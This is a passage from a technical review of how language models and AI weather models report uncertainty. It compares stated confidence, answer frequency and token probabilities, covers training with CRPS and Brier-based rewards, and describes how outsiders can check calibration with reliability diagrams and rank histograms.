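Most comparisons report discrimination as well as calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it unchanged but could make the calibration much worse.

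*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence in 23 open models, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probability was the best calibrated and the best at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Answer frequency over ten runs was the second-best calibrated, followed by verbal hedges such as "probably", which the researchers converted to probabilities using ratings by native speakers. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated.

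Asking a model to write a hedge with its answer made its token probabilities less well calibrated, raising the average expected calibration error (ECE) for the option letter from 0.11 to 0.28. Without answer options, token probabilities were no longer better calibrated than hedges. In a check on mid-sized tuned models, their ECE was 0.54, against 0.49 for hedges. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and differences in accuracy didn't fully explain the gap.

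Instruction tuning made token probabilities and answer frequencies better at separating right from wrong answers but worse calibrated. It improved the calibration of stated percentages and hedges, which Terranova and colleagues attribute to the models' greater ability to follow instructions and produce structured output.

Two other studies compare stated confidence, answer frequency and a self-check. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini on trivia, academic questions and school maths. Each of its five rounds used 500 questions from each set, with five answers per question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions and measured how many of three additional answers agreed with the original.

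| Models | Confidence measure | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four (Fang and colleagues) | Stated | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| | Answer frequency | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.678 |
| | Self-check | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.668 |
| DeepSeek Flash (Meyer and colleagues) | Stated | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.956 |
| | Answer frequency | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.765 |
| | Self-check | 0.133 | 0.132 | 0.920 |
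| Claude Sonnet 5 (Meyer and colleagues) | Stated | 0.048 | 0.049 | 0.937 |
| | Answer frequency | 0.144 | 0.148 | 0.790 |
| | Self-check | 0.075 | 0.061 | 0.959 |

The averages for the first four models don't show how widely the models differed. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.53 for Llama and 0.10 for o3-mini. Answer frequency had a lower ECE than stated confidence in all of these models except gpt-oss-20B, and a higher AUROC in all four.

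Stated confidence did much better for DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. These models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, so consistently high confidence would have looked calibrated whether or not it was informative. But their stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC. This evidence is thin because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight.

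The test also put answer frequency at a disadvantage. Three additional answers allow only four possible values, from 0 to 100%. The program that compared them matched names rather than meanings, and it had also marked some correct answers as errors because of their wording. Such mistakes make a model look overconfident. DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% after Meyer and colleagues checked the errors by hand.

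Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, also found that stated confidence did better on average. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions and measured only AUROC. In mathematics, other sciences and the humanities, one stated confidence discriminated better than agreement between two answers, and the average of eight stated confidences discriminated better than agreement among eight answers. Law was an exception, with an AUROC of 0.67 for agreement among eight answers and 0.59 for the average of eight stated confidences.

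These results don't show which method is better calibrated in general. The studies where answer frequency did better used mostly small models and at least five answers, while stated confidence did better in newer or reasoning models.

### The main failure of each measure

A model that makes the same mistake every time appears certain when its answers are repeated. In the TriviaQA test, DeepSeek got nine questions wrong, and on four of them all three additional answers agreed with the original. The same happened on two of the eight questions Sonnet got wrong. More runs would measure the answer frequency more precisely, but they wouldn't reveal a mistake the model makes every time.

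Stated confidence tends to fall on a few round numbers. Terranova and colleagues found that models favoured multiples of 5, and the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for correctness never gave a confidence below 85%. If most answers get 90% or 95%, a user can't tell which to check first. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, explain that people use round numbers to signal that they are approximating, so a listener takes "65%" loosely. A reader may take the same figure from a model as a precise estimate. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues also report calibration errors of up to 44% in five commercial models.

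Stated confidence also depends on how the model is asked for it. Meyer and colleagues asked again about the same answers, once with a paraphrased prompt and once for the probability of being wrong. Depending on the model and prompt, 4% to 9% of answers crossed an 80% confidence threshold, so a user who checks every answer below 80% would check a different set if the wording changed.

Stated confidence may be even less useful in long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents, each taking up to 50 steps to try to complete a task. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling the steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs.

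### Intervals for numerical estimates

Language models usually state intervals that are too narrow. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small commercial models for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is an exponent of ten, 13 in this example. On average, intervals meant to contain 99% of the answers contained about 65%, and asking for a higher confidence level barely changed that share.

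For GPT-4o-mini, they also built intervals from token probabilities. They had the model reply with only a whole number, read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens, and included numbers from most to least likely until their combined probability reached the target.

| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Interval score, stated | Interval score, token probabilities |
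|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 |

Token probabilities gave much better coverage at every level, but their interval score was worse at 90%, probably because the width of the intervals worsened the score more than the extra coverage improved it.

This comparison also suggests how repeated estimates would perform, because many answers to the same short prompt at a temperature of 1 would follow nearly the same token probabilities. Using only a few answers would give worse results. Even if M independent estimates came from the same distribution as the outcome, the range from the lowest to the highest would contain the outcome with probability (M − 1)/(M + 1), which is 82% for ten estimates. Reaching 90% takes 19 estimates, and 99% takes 199.

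Another remedy is to widen the stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues used questions with known answers to measure how far the right answers fell outside the model's intervals, chose the margin that would have reached the target coverage, and widened every new interval by that margin at both ends. This brought coverage close to the target and lowered GPT-4o-mini's interval score to 20.8 for 90% intervals and 109.0 for 99% intervals. The method, called conformal prediction, guarantees the target coverage on average only if new questions resemble the old ones.

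### Forecasts of real numbers

Larger models with access to news are also overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numbers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search articles published up to August 2025.

| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
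|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.5% |

Coverage was generally better in newer models of the same family. It was above 80% for most models when the true number was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when the true number exceeded 100,000.

Qin and Andriushchenko also tested a prompt that asked GPT-5.4 for an interval without specifying a confidence level. Coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and the average interval score, computed on logarithms so that large numbers don't dominate, worsened from 7.3 to 11.4. For scale, an interval of 90 to 110 scores 0.2 if it contains the outcome and 6.4 if the outcome is 150. More reasoning raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73% in a test without article search, but had little effect on GPT-5.1.

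Models can also state a whole distribution. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to do this for each of 178 statistics about salaries, company finances and health, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a given blood mercury level. Most of these statistics are too specific to have been published. The models chose a type of distribution and its parameters, and the researchers compared the CRPS of the models' distributions with that of an estimate from five random observations.

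The CRPS of o4-mini was 1.01 times that of the five observations for company finances, 1.17 times for health and 2.42 times for salaries. GPT-4o did worse on all three. Adding o4-mini's distribution to the five observations still improved the estimate about 70% of the time.

Stated quantiles have a similar weakness. In *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 received eight similar examples and wrote nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. Its upper quantiles were too low and its distributions were too narrow. Its CRPS skill score was 0.33, where 0 means no better than a reference forecast and 1 is perfect.

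### Combining the two and what it costs

The errors in answer frequency and stated confidence are partly different, so averaging the two can separate right from wrong answers better than either alone. Del and colleagues tested an equally weighted average. The table shows AUROC, averaged over their three reasoning models.

| Confidence measure | Runs | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
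| Stated | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Answer frequency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Answer frequency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining answer frequency with stated confidence over two runs beat using either measure alone over eight runs, with about a quarter of the computation. Two answers either agree or differ, so answer frequency can only be 100% or 50%. Stated confidence then ranks the questions within each of these two groups. The choice of weights made little difference as long as both measures had some weight.

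The second run still roughly doubles the compute needed to answer, and Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each run of a reasoning model. Going from two runs to eight quadruples the compute and adds about 0.02 to AUROC outside mathematics. Stated confidence adds only a few tokens to a reply that the user needs anyway.

The gain may not carry over to every model. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement among three additional answers. AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, but both changes could be due to chance. Such an average can rank answers well without being a calibrated probability. ECE rose slightly for DeepSeek and from 0.048 to 0.075 for Sonnet.

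Recalibration takes less computation, but it requires questions with known answers. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve that converts each stated confidence into the success rate observed at that level, with the constraint that the curve never falls as confidence rises. This cut the error in Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on SimpleQA from 0.47 to 0.03. Part of that gain probably came from lowering confidence overall, since the model rarely answers such questions correctly. The curve corrects overconfidence but not clustering, because answers with the same stated confidence still get the same value.

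Researchers with access to a model's internal states can avoid repeated runs on each new question. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) trains a small predictor on those states, using the quantile score, to estimate the spread of the numbers the model would give if asked many times. Training still requires repeated answers. Because the predictor learns how much the model's answers vary rather than how far they are from the truth, it would also predict a narrow spread when the model consistently makes the same error.

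## What happens when models are trained on scores of their own samples?

Training a model on a score changes its forecasts, so a flaw in the score that hardly matters in evaluation can affect every forecast the model makes. Training also tends to use few samples, because each one requires computation, and the plug-in and fair scores differ most when there are few samples.

### A weather model trained on two or four members

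The first AI weather models made a single forecast, and developers trained them to minimize the squared error. When a storm's future position is uncertain, such a model's best forecast is an average over the possible positions, so its maps become blurrier further ahead. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECMWF model trained on a version of the CRPS instead. For each date in the training data, several copies of one network start from the same weather, each with its own random numbers. The copies don't share their forecasts, so the forecasts are independent draws. The training software then compares them with the actual weather and adjusts the network.

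Lang and colleagues trained one version with grid points about 110 km apart using four ensemble members, and another with points about 30 km apart using two members to save computation. With two members, forecasts with only 38% of the right spread would get the best plug-in CRPS, as in Ferro's bell-curve example.

The fair CRPS removes this bias, but it can fail to penalize a member that is far from the outcome. Suppose the temperature is 20 degrees, three of four members are exactly 20, and the fourth is 50. The average distance to the outcome is 30/4 = 7.5. Three of the six pairs of members are 30 degrees apart and the other three are identical, so the average distance between members is 15. The score subtracts half of that, 7.5, from the average distance to the outcome, which gives 0, the same as if all four members were exactly 20. The score is 0 wherever the fourth member is, so training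 on it does not move that member toward 20.

| Fourth member (°C) | Fair CRPS | Plug-in CRPS | Almost fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 0 | 30 | 1.5 |

Exact matches may sound unlikely, but developers often train networks with low-precision numbers to save computation, which rounds nearby values to the same number. Lang and colleagues therefore use the almost fair CRPS:

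α × fair CRPS + (1 − α) × plug-in CRPS, with α = 0.95.

The small plug-in part penalizes the stray member, but it also restores a little of the bias towards narrow forecasts, because it multiplies the fair score's credit for spread by 1 − (1 − α)/M. With two members this factor is 0.975, the same as for the plug-in CRPS with 40 members. With four members it is the same as for the plug-in CRPS with 80 members. The best spread in the bell-curve example is then 0.95 with two members and 0.98 with four, so the plug-in part narrows the forecast only slightly.

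### Fifty members from a model trained on two

Because each member is generated separately, a model trained on two members can produce any number of them. Lang and colleagues compared 50-member forecasts from February to September 2024 with those of the ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, whose grid points are about 9 km apart. Both systems started from the same 50 estimates of the current weather and forecast 15 days ahead.

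The AI forecasts were 5% to 20% better than the physics-based ones for most variables above the surface. The finer version was also better for most surface variables. Its rain forecasts were better for about the first eight days and worse towards the end, which Lang and colleagues attribute to too little spread. The AI forecasts for the stratosphere were often worse, probably because the training score gave little weight to levels with low air pressure.

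The spread was too large for some variables, especially the height of the 500 hPa pressure level outside the tropics. The cause is probably the 50 starting estimates rather than the score. They include extra variation that the ECMWF adds to make its physics-based ensemble reliable, and the AI model likely needs less of it because its errors are smaller. In first tests, changing the size of these variations improved reliability.

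The AI model's maps kept realistic detail even ten days ahead, though training on the CRPS doesn't guarantee this. The CRPS scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't directly reward realistic patterns. An early version of the model developed spurious small-scale ripples in longer forecasts. Lang and colleagues removed them without changing the score, by making the network smooth the previous weather map before adding the predicted change.

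Although the model was trained on forecasts of at most three days, its eight-member forecasts of up to 46 days beat the physics-based system on many variables. Much of this advantage came from smaller constant biases. After correction for these biases, the AI model was still better for the first two to three weeks of the forecast, and the two were similar after that.

The ECMWF began regularly running an ensemble version of the AI model in July 2025, alongside the physics-based ensemble. Lang and colleagues' model still depends on the physics-based system for its starting weather conditions, both in training and in use.

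### A language model that can't compute probabilities

Most language models train on the logarithmic score of the next token. CALM, the model for which Shao and colleagues designed BrierLM, can't do this because it gives up token probabilities to save computation. It predicts the next four tokens together, as a list of 128 numbers. A separate network converts text into these lists and back, recovering more than 99.9% of the tokens.

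There are infinitely many possible lists, so the model can't assign a probability to each one and can only sample. The last part of the network combines a summary of the text so far with fresh random numbers and outputs one list. The energy score suits this design because it needs only samples and the distances between them.

At each training step, the software draws eight lists from the model and measures how far they are from the list for the actual text and from one another. The list for the actual text is also slightly random, because the converting network turns each piece of text into a bell curve around a list. The software therefore draws 100 versions of that list, which takes little computation and makes the score less noisy.

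Drawing more samples from the model during training improved the results, with little gain beyond eight. A small version of the model scored 4.37 on BrierLM (higher is better) with two samples, 4.70 with eight and 4.72 with twelve. Training with eight samples took about a fifth more computation than training with two.

The main comparison is with conventional models of the same basic design:

| Model | Parameters | Training computation (10²⁰ operations) | Computation per token (10⁸ operations) | BrierLM |
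|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, small | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
| CALM, medium | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| Conventional, medium | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| CALM, large | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| Conventional, large | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM, extra large | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

Each CALM model scores slightly worse than the conventional model above it but needs less computation. The medium CALM model, for example, uses 44% less in training and 34% less per token than the small conventional model.

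CALM saves compute by predicting four tokens at once, not by using the energy score. When it predicted only one token at a time, it used more compute than a conventional model and did worse. But training with the energy score led to a higher BrierLM than diffusion or flow matching, two other ways of training a network to generate lists of numbers. A network trained with the energy score also generates a list in one pass, whereas flow matching needed about four steps to come close to its best quality and diffusion needed many more.

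CALM's design also makes later training harder. The usual reinforcement learning methods raise the log probability of rewarded answers, and CALM can't compute log probabilities. Shao and colleagues leave this as an open problem.

### Why a group score gives no signal

In the weather model and CALM, a small change to the network moves each sample slightly. The training software can calculate how that movement affects the score and use the result to decide which way to change the network. This doesn't work for an ordinary language model, because a token is either picked or not. Developers instead use reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each answer.

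A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

Comparing each sample's reward with the group's average works when each answer is right or wrong on its own, but the CRPS is calculated for the whole set. If 12 predictions have a CRPS of 0.9 and each receives a reward of −0.9, their average is also −0.9. Every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs a way to divide the score among the samples.

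### Rewarding what each prediction adds

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward each prediction by how much worse the CRPS would be if that prediction were left out.

Suppose a model predicts 3, 4 and 8, and the outcome is 5. The average distance to the outcome is 2, and the plug-in credit for spread is 1.11, so the CRPS is 0.89. The CRPS would be 1.00 without the 3, and 1.25 without the 4 or without the 8. Each prediction's reward is the amount by which it lowers the CRPS, which is 0.11 for the 3 and 0.36 each for the 4 and the 8.

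The next table shows the rewards after GRPO subtracts the group's average. For comparison, it includes both a reward based on each prediction's squared error and the leave-one-out reward that the fair CRPS would give.

| Prediction | Squared error | Leave-one-out, plug-in CRPS | Leave-one-out, fair CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.67 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | +3.67 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| 8 | −4.33 | +0.08 | +0.67 |

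Squared error strongly discourages the 8 because it is the furthest from the outcome. Under the plug-in CRPS, the 8 is as valuable as the 4 because it is the only prediction above the outcome. The fair CRPS favours the 8 even more, because pairing the 8 with either other prediction would bracket the outcome and score 0. The model can't exploit this by arranging its predictions around the outcome, because it makes each one in a separate run.

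Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 12 predictions per input on five tasks: estimating the running time of GPU code, the memory use of Python programs and three properties of molecules. They compared their reward with squared error and with ordinary training on the correct answers. The table shows the CRPS of the predictions, rescaled for each task.

| Task | Trained on correct answers | Squared-error reward | Leave-one-out reward |
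|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.307 | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Memory use | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Solubility in water | 0.307 | 0.296 | 0.279 |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | 0.420 |
| Affinity for fat | 0.505 | 0.561 | 0.498 |

The leave-one-out reward had the best CRPS on every task except running time. Its average prediction was also the most accurate of the three on all five tasks. For running time, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.66, against 0.61 for training on correct answers and 0.60 for squared error. Adding a bonus for varied predictions to the squared-error reward didn't produce this gain. Specialized models that use the three-dimensional structure of molecules were still more accurate on the molecule tasks.

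#### The bias from 12 samples

Park and colleagues use the plug-in CRPS, so with 12 samples the credit for spread is 11/12 of what it should be. In the bell-curve example, a model would score best with a spread of 0.85 instead of 1. Subtracting the group's average reward makes the bias slightly larger. The score of the full set is part of all 12 rewards, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves only the scores of sets of 11, for which the best spread is 0.84.

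Park and colleagues acknowledge that the score is "slightly conservative" about spread. They didn't test the fair CRPS, which would remove this bias from the score without extra computation but might make the rewards noisier.

The trained model's predictions seem too narrow, but the plug-in score can explain only part of this. On the running-time task, the true value lay between the lowest and highest of the 12 predictions 53.6% of the time, up from 37.7% with the squared-error reward. This would happen 85% of the time if predictions and true values came from the same distribution, and still about 79% of the time if the predictions had 0.85 times the spread of the true values.

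A more important cause may be that every training input has one fixed answer. The model gets the best possible CRPS by giving that answer every time, so it can learn to be certain about examples it has seen. It may then be too certain about new ones, as with the repeated training on solved mathematics problems described earlier. Park and colleagues attribute the worse CRPS for running time to overly narrow predictions for a few difficult examples.

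They also report that 90% intervals missed their target coverage by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.15 after training on correct answers and 0.42 after training on squared error. However, they first rescaled the spread of each model's predictions to correct for overconfidence or underconfidence. The result shows that spread was a good guide to which predictions were uncertain, but not that the raw samples had the right spread.

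### Rewarding answers that are too rare

The leave-one-out CRPS works for numbers. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, designed a reward for categories, to correct the failure described earlier in which models can't sample from a distribution stated in the prompt. Each answer's reward is

2 × (target probability of the answer − its share of the other answers in the group).

An answer's reward is positive if it appears less often among the model's other answers than the target specifies, and negative if it appears more often. Suppose the target is 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, and the model's six answers are A, A, A, B, C and one invalid answer.

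| Answer | Target | Share of the other five | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three times) | 50% | 40% | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| B | 30% | 0% | 0.6 | +0.33 |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0.4 | +0.13 |
| Invalid | 0% | 0% | 0 | −0.27 |

An answer doesn't count towards its own share, for the same reason that a fair score never compares a member with itself. Counting it would train the model to repeat itself.

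Arabi and colleagues prove that, before the average is subtracted, this reward on average reduces the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the target. In Brier's original version of the score, that sum is also how much worse the model's expected score is than an honest report's. The same reward could therefore train a model on questions whose true probabilities nobody knows, if the developer set the target to 1 for the answer that turned out to be right and 0 for every other answer. Arabi and colleagues trained only on stated targets.

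Subtracting the average reward slightly encourages repetition. With groups of 64, as in the experiments, this shifts the best distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation distance. With groups of two, the method would fail because the shares would cancel and the model would do best by always giving the most likely answer.

#### Results on stated distributions

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 distributions from five families, including biased coins and binomial distributions. Before training, the model's probability of heads was 0.678 when it was prompted to produce heads with a probability of 0.005. After training, it was 0.041, which is much closer but still about eight times too high. That error matters if the rare outcome is a disaster.

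The next table gives the median error, measured as total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Unseen settings are new parameters for four of the training families, and unseen families are kinds of distribution absent from training. Supervised training directly adjusts the model's probabilities to match the stated ones.

| Model | Unseen settings | Unseen families | Knowledge test (MMLU) | Instruction test (IFEval) |
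|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.483 | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training | 0.094 | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Training on the new reward | 0.161 | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward removed 67% of the error on unseen settings but only 36% on unseen families. Supervised training did better on unseen settings but badly damaged the model's other abilities. Using the right answer to adjust the temperature for each target removed only 19% of the error on unseen families.

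Two simpler rewards did worse. In the first, Arabi and colleagues split 256 answers into four groups of 64 and gave every answer its group's score, so that scores could differ between groups. Typical error on the main training targets was the same after training as before. The group score also has a bias similar to the plug-in Brier score's. For some targets, it favours never giving answers whose probability is below 1/64.

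The second reward indicated only whether an answer was too common or too rare, not by how much. It worked about as well as the full reward on most families but failed on distributions with many rare outcomes, where the median distance from the target was 0.60, versus 0.10 for the full reward. An answer with a target probability of 0.1% gets a positive average reward until the model gives it about 1.1% of the time.

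#### From stated probabilities to survey opinions

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on draws from urns and on answers to opinion surveys from different countries. Training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and 61% to 72% of the error on an untrained task about book preferences. Training also lowered the knowledge score by 2.1 points.

They also removed the probabilities from the prompts, so the model had to infer them from the urn's contents or the respondent's country. Training still removed 56% to 69% of the error. This is their closest test to a real forecast, because the model has to work out the distribution as well as sample from it. But the experiments cover only one small model and questions with a limited set of possible answers. Free text would need a measure of similarity between answers, which Arabi and colleagues leave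 for later work.

### Several answers with probabilities in one response

A model can tell a user which answers are plausible without sampling at all. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason once and then list several different answers, each with a confidence. In one example, the model is given a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%.

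Their reward extends the earlier combination of correctness and the Brier score. The model gets a point for each right answer on the list and loses the average Brier score of the stated confidences. With three answers, one that has a chance p of being right and an honest confidence adds

p − p(1 − p)/3

to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the best list contains the three most likely answers. A separate reward discourages repeated answers, and if only one answer can be right, the confidences must not add up to more than 100%.

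Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on medical diagnosis, HotpotQA questions with some of the necessary information removed, and short programming problems. For comparison, they trained the same model to give one answer with a confidence, then ran it several times to produce a set of the same size.

| Test | Method | Right answers per set | First or single answer right | Tokens per set |
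|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Separate runs | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| | One response | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA | Separate runs | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| | One response | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| Programming | Separate runs | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| | One response | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

Listing several answers in one response produced more right answers with less than half the tokens, because the model reasons only once. Asking the single-answer model for a list without further training didn't have the same effect, and on diagnosis it gave only 0.49 right answers per set. However, the first diagnosis listed by the newly trained model was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so a user who will act on only one diagnosis would be better off with the single-answer model.

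The Brier score applies directly to the confidences stated in such a list, though the list can't be scored as a random sample. Puri and colleagues also report better calibration for the list as a whole, meaning that the model's implied chance of including at least one right answer was closer to how often it did.

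## How can an outsider check each kind of report?

An outsider can check whether a report of uncertainty matches what happens in the world, and whether the model produced it in the way the provider describes. A report can pass one check and fail the other. For example, ten samples that really came from a poor model may all be wrong, and a set of temperatures that fits the weather well may have come from a different model. The first check requires many questions whose answers are now known, while the second can be done without known answers if the evaluator has access to the model.

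### Reliability diagrams for probabilities

To check explicit probabilities, an evaluator groups forecasts by stated probability and calculates how often the events in each group happened. A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Rainy days | Usual range for a calibrated forecaster |
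|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 27 | 12 to 28 |
| 50% | 100 | 52 | 40 to 60 |
| 80% | 100 | 66 | 72 to 88 |

The last column gives the range that a calibrated forecaster's count would fall in about 95% of the time. Chance could explain 27 rainy days after forecasts of 20%, but 66 rainy days after forecasts of 80% are evidence of overconfidence.

These ranges come from the standard error of a share, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true probability and n the number of forecasts. The observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time. Fixing it within a margin m therefore takes

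n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

resolved questions. For a margin of 5 percentage points, that is about 385 questions if p is near 50% and 246 if it is near 20% or 80%. A diagram with ten groups, centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, takes about 2,600 in total. The formula assumes independent outcomes, so 100 forecasts for neighbouring towns on one day provide much less evidence than 100 forecasts for different weeks.

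### Coverage counts for quantiles

To check quantiles, an evaluator counts how many outcomes fall below each one. Suppose a model gives 5% and 95% quantiles for the temperature on 200 days. About ten outcomes should fall below the 5% quantile and about ten above the 95% quantile. If 2 fall below and 18 above, both quantiles are too low, since correct quantiles would usually give counts between 4 and 16. The interval between them still contains 180 outcomes, exactly the expected 90%, so an evaluator should count the two ends separately.

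Measuring the coverage of a 90% interval to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 resolved questions. Large errors take fewer questions to detect. The best model in *QuantSightBench* covered 79% of outcomes with its 90% intervals, and about 70 questions would give an 80% chance of finding a shortfall of that size statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Errors in extreme quantiles take many more questions to detect. If outcomes exceed a 99% quantile 2% of the time instead of 1%, an outsider needs about 1,000 questions to have the same chance of detecting the error.

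### Rank histograms for samples

To check sample sets, the evaluator sorts each set and notes which gap contains the outcome. If the samples are 2, 4 and 9 and the outcome is 5, the outcome is in the third of four gaps, counting the ranges below 2 and above 9. A rank histogram shows how often the outcome landed in each gap over many forecasts. Ferro notes that an evaluator can't use the histogram to grade a single forecast, as they could with a score.

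If the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the outcome is equally likely to take any rank among them, from lowest to highest. The bars then differ only by chance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The table shows the expected counts for 1,100 forecasts with ten members each.

| How the ten members arise | Each outer bar | Middle bar | Each other inner bar |
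|---|---|---|---|
| Honest draws | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Placed for the best plug-in CRPS | 55 | 110 | 110 |
| Ten copies of one honest draw | 550 | 0 | 0 |
| Five absurdly low, five absurdly high | 0 | 1,100 | 0 |

If the sample members are chosen to optimize the plug-in CRPS, the outer bars of the rank histogram will be half as high as the inner ones. An evaluator can detect this with about 150 resolved forecasts by combining the counts in the two outer bars.

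A histogram with high outer bars usually means the members are too close together, and one with a hump in the middle means they are too spread out. If the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, the bars slope. Language models often repeat round numbers or dates, so the outcome may equal several members. The evaluator then has to choose at random among the gaps it touches. Answers without an order, such as names, have no ranks, so the evaluator can instead treat answer frequencies as probabilities and draw a reliability diagram.

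### Why a flat histogram does not prove a good forecast

*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that unreliable sets can also produce a flat histogram. The simulation by Gneiting and colleagues in the first section includes two clear cases. The climatological forecaster, which ignores the current weather, has a perfectly flat histogram. Hamill's forecaster is wrong every time, but the share of outcomes below any of its quantiles is within 0.32 percentage points of the right level. Over 10,000 forecasts, chance alone typically moves a share near one half by 0.5 points.

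Splitting the forecasts into groups can reveal errors that cancel overall. In the rounds of that simulation where the true centre is 1, about 84% of outcomes lie above the climatological forecaster's median, which is always 0. An evaluator of real weather forecasts could draw separate histograms for days that followed warm and cold mornings. A combined histogram can also make the spread look too narrow when it isn't. If a model is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, the combined histogram has high outer bars even if the model's spread is right in both seasons.

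Histograms for separate quantities also don't test how the quantities vary together. Suppose admissions at two hospitals rise and fall together, but a model samples them independently. Each hospital's histogram can be flat, while a histogram of the total has high outer bars because the real totals vary more than the forecast ones. An evaluator can draw the histogram of the total only if each sample includes admissions for both hospitals.

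Correlated cases can distort a histogram too. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) describes the effects of correlation over time and between members, and a way to filter them out. The paper tests this method on temperature and wind forecasts for 90 US weather stations. For a significance test, the 2001 paper advises using cases far enough apart in time and space to count as independent.

### Contradictions that need no outcomes

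An outsider can spot some errors before any question resolves. Suppose a model states a 35% chance that tomorrow's temperature will exceed 30 degrees and, in a separate conversation, a 75% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100% but add up to 110%. Lowering each by 5 percentage points reduces the sum of their Brier scores, where lower is better, by 0.005 whether or not the temperature exceeds 30 degrees.

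The chance of exceeding 35 degrees also can't be higher than the chance of exceeding 30, and a 95% quantile can't be below the 90% quantile. A 75% quantile of 30 degrees contradicts a stated 40% chance of exceeding 30. The evaluator should ask related questions in separate conversations, because within one conversation a model can adjust its later answers to fit the earlier ones.

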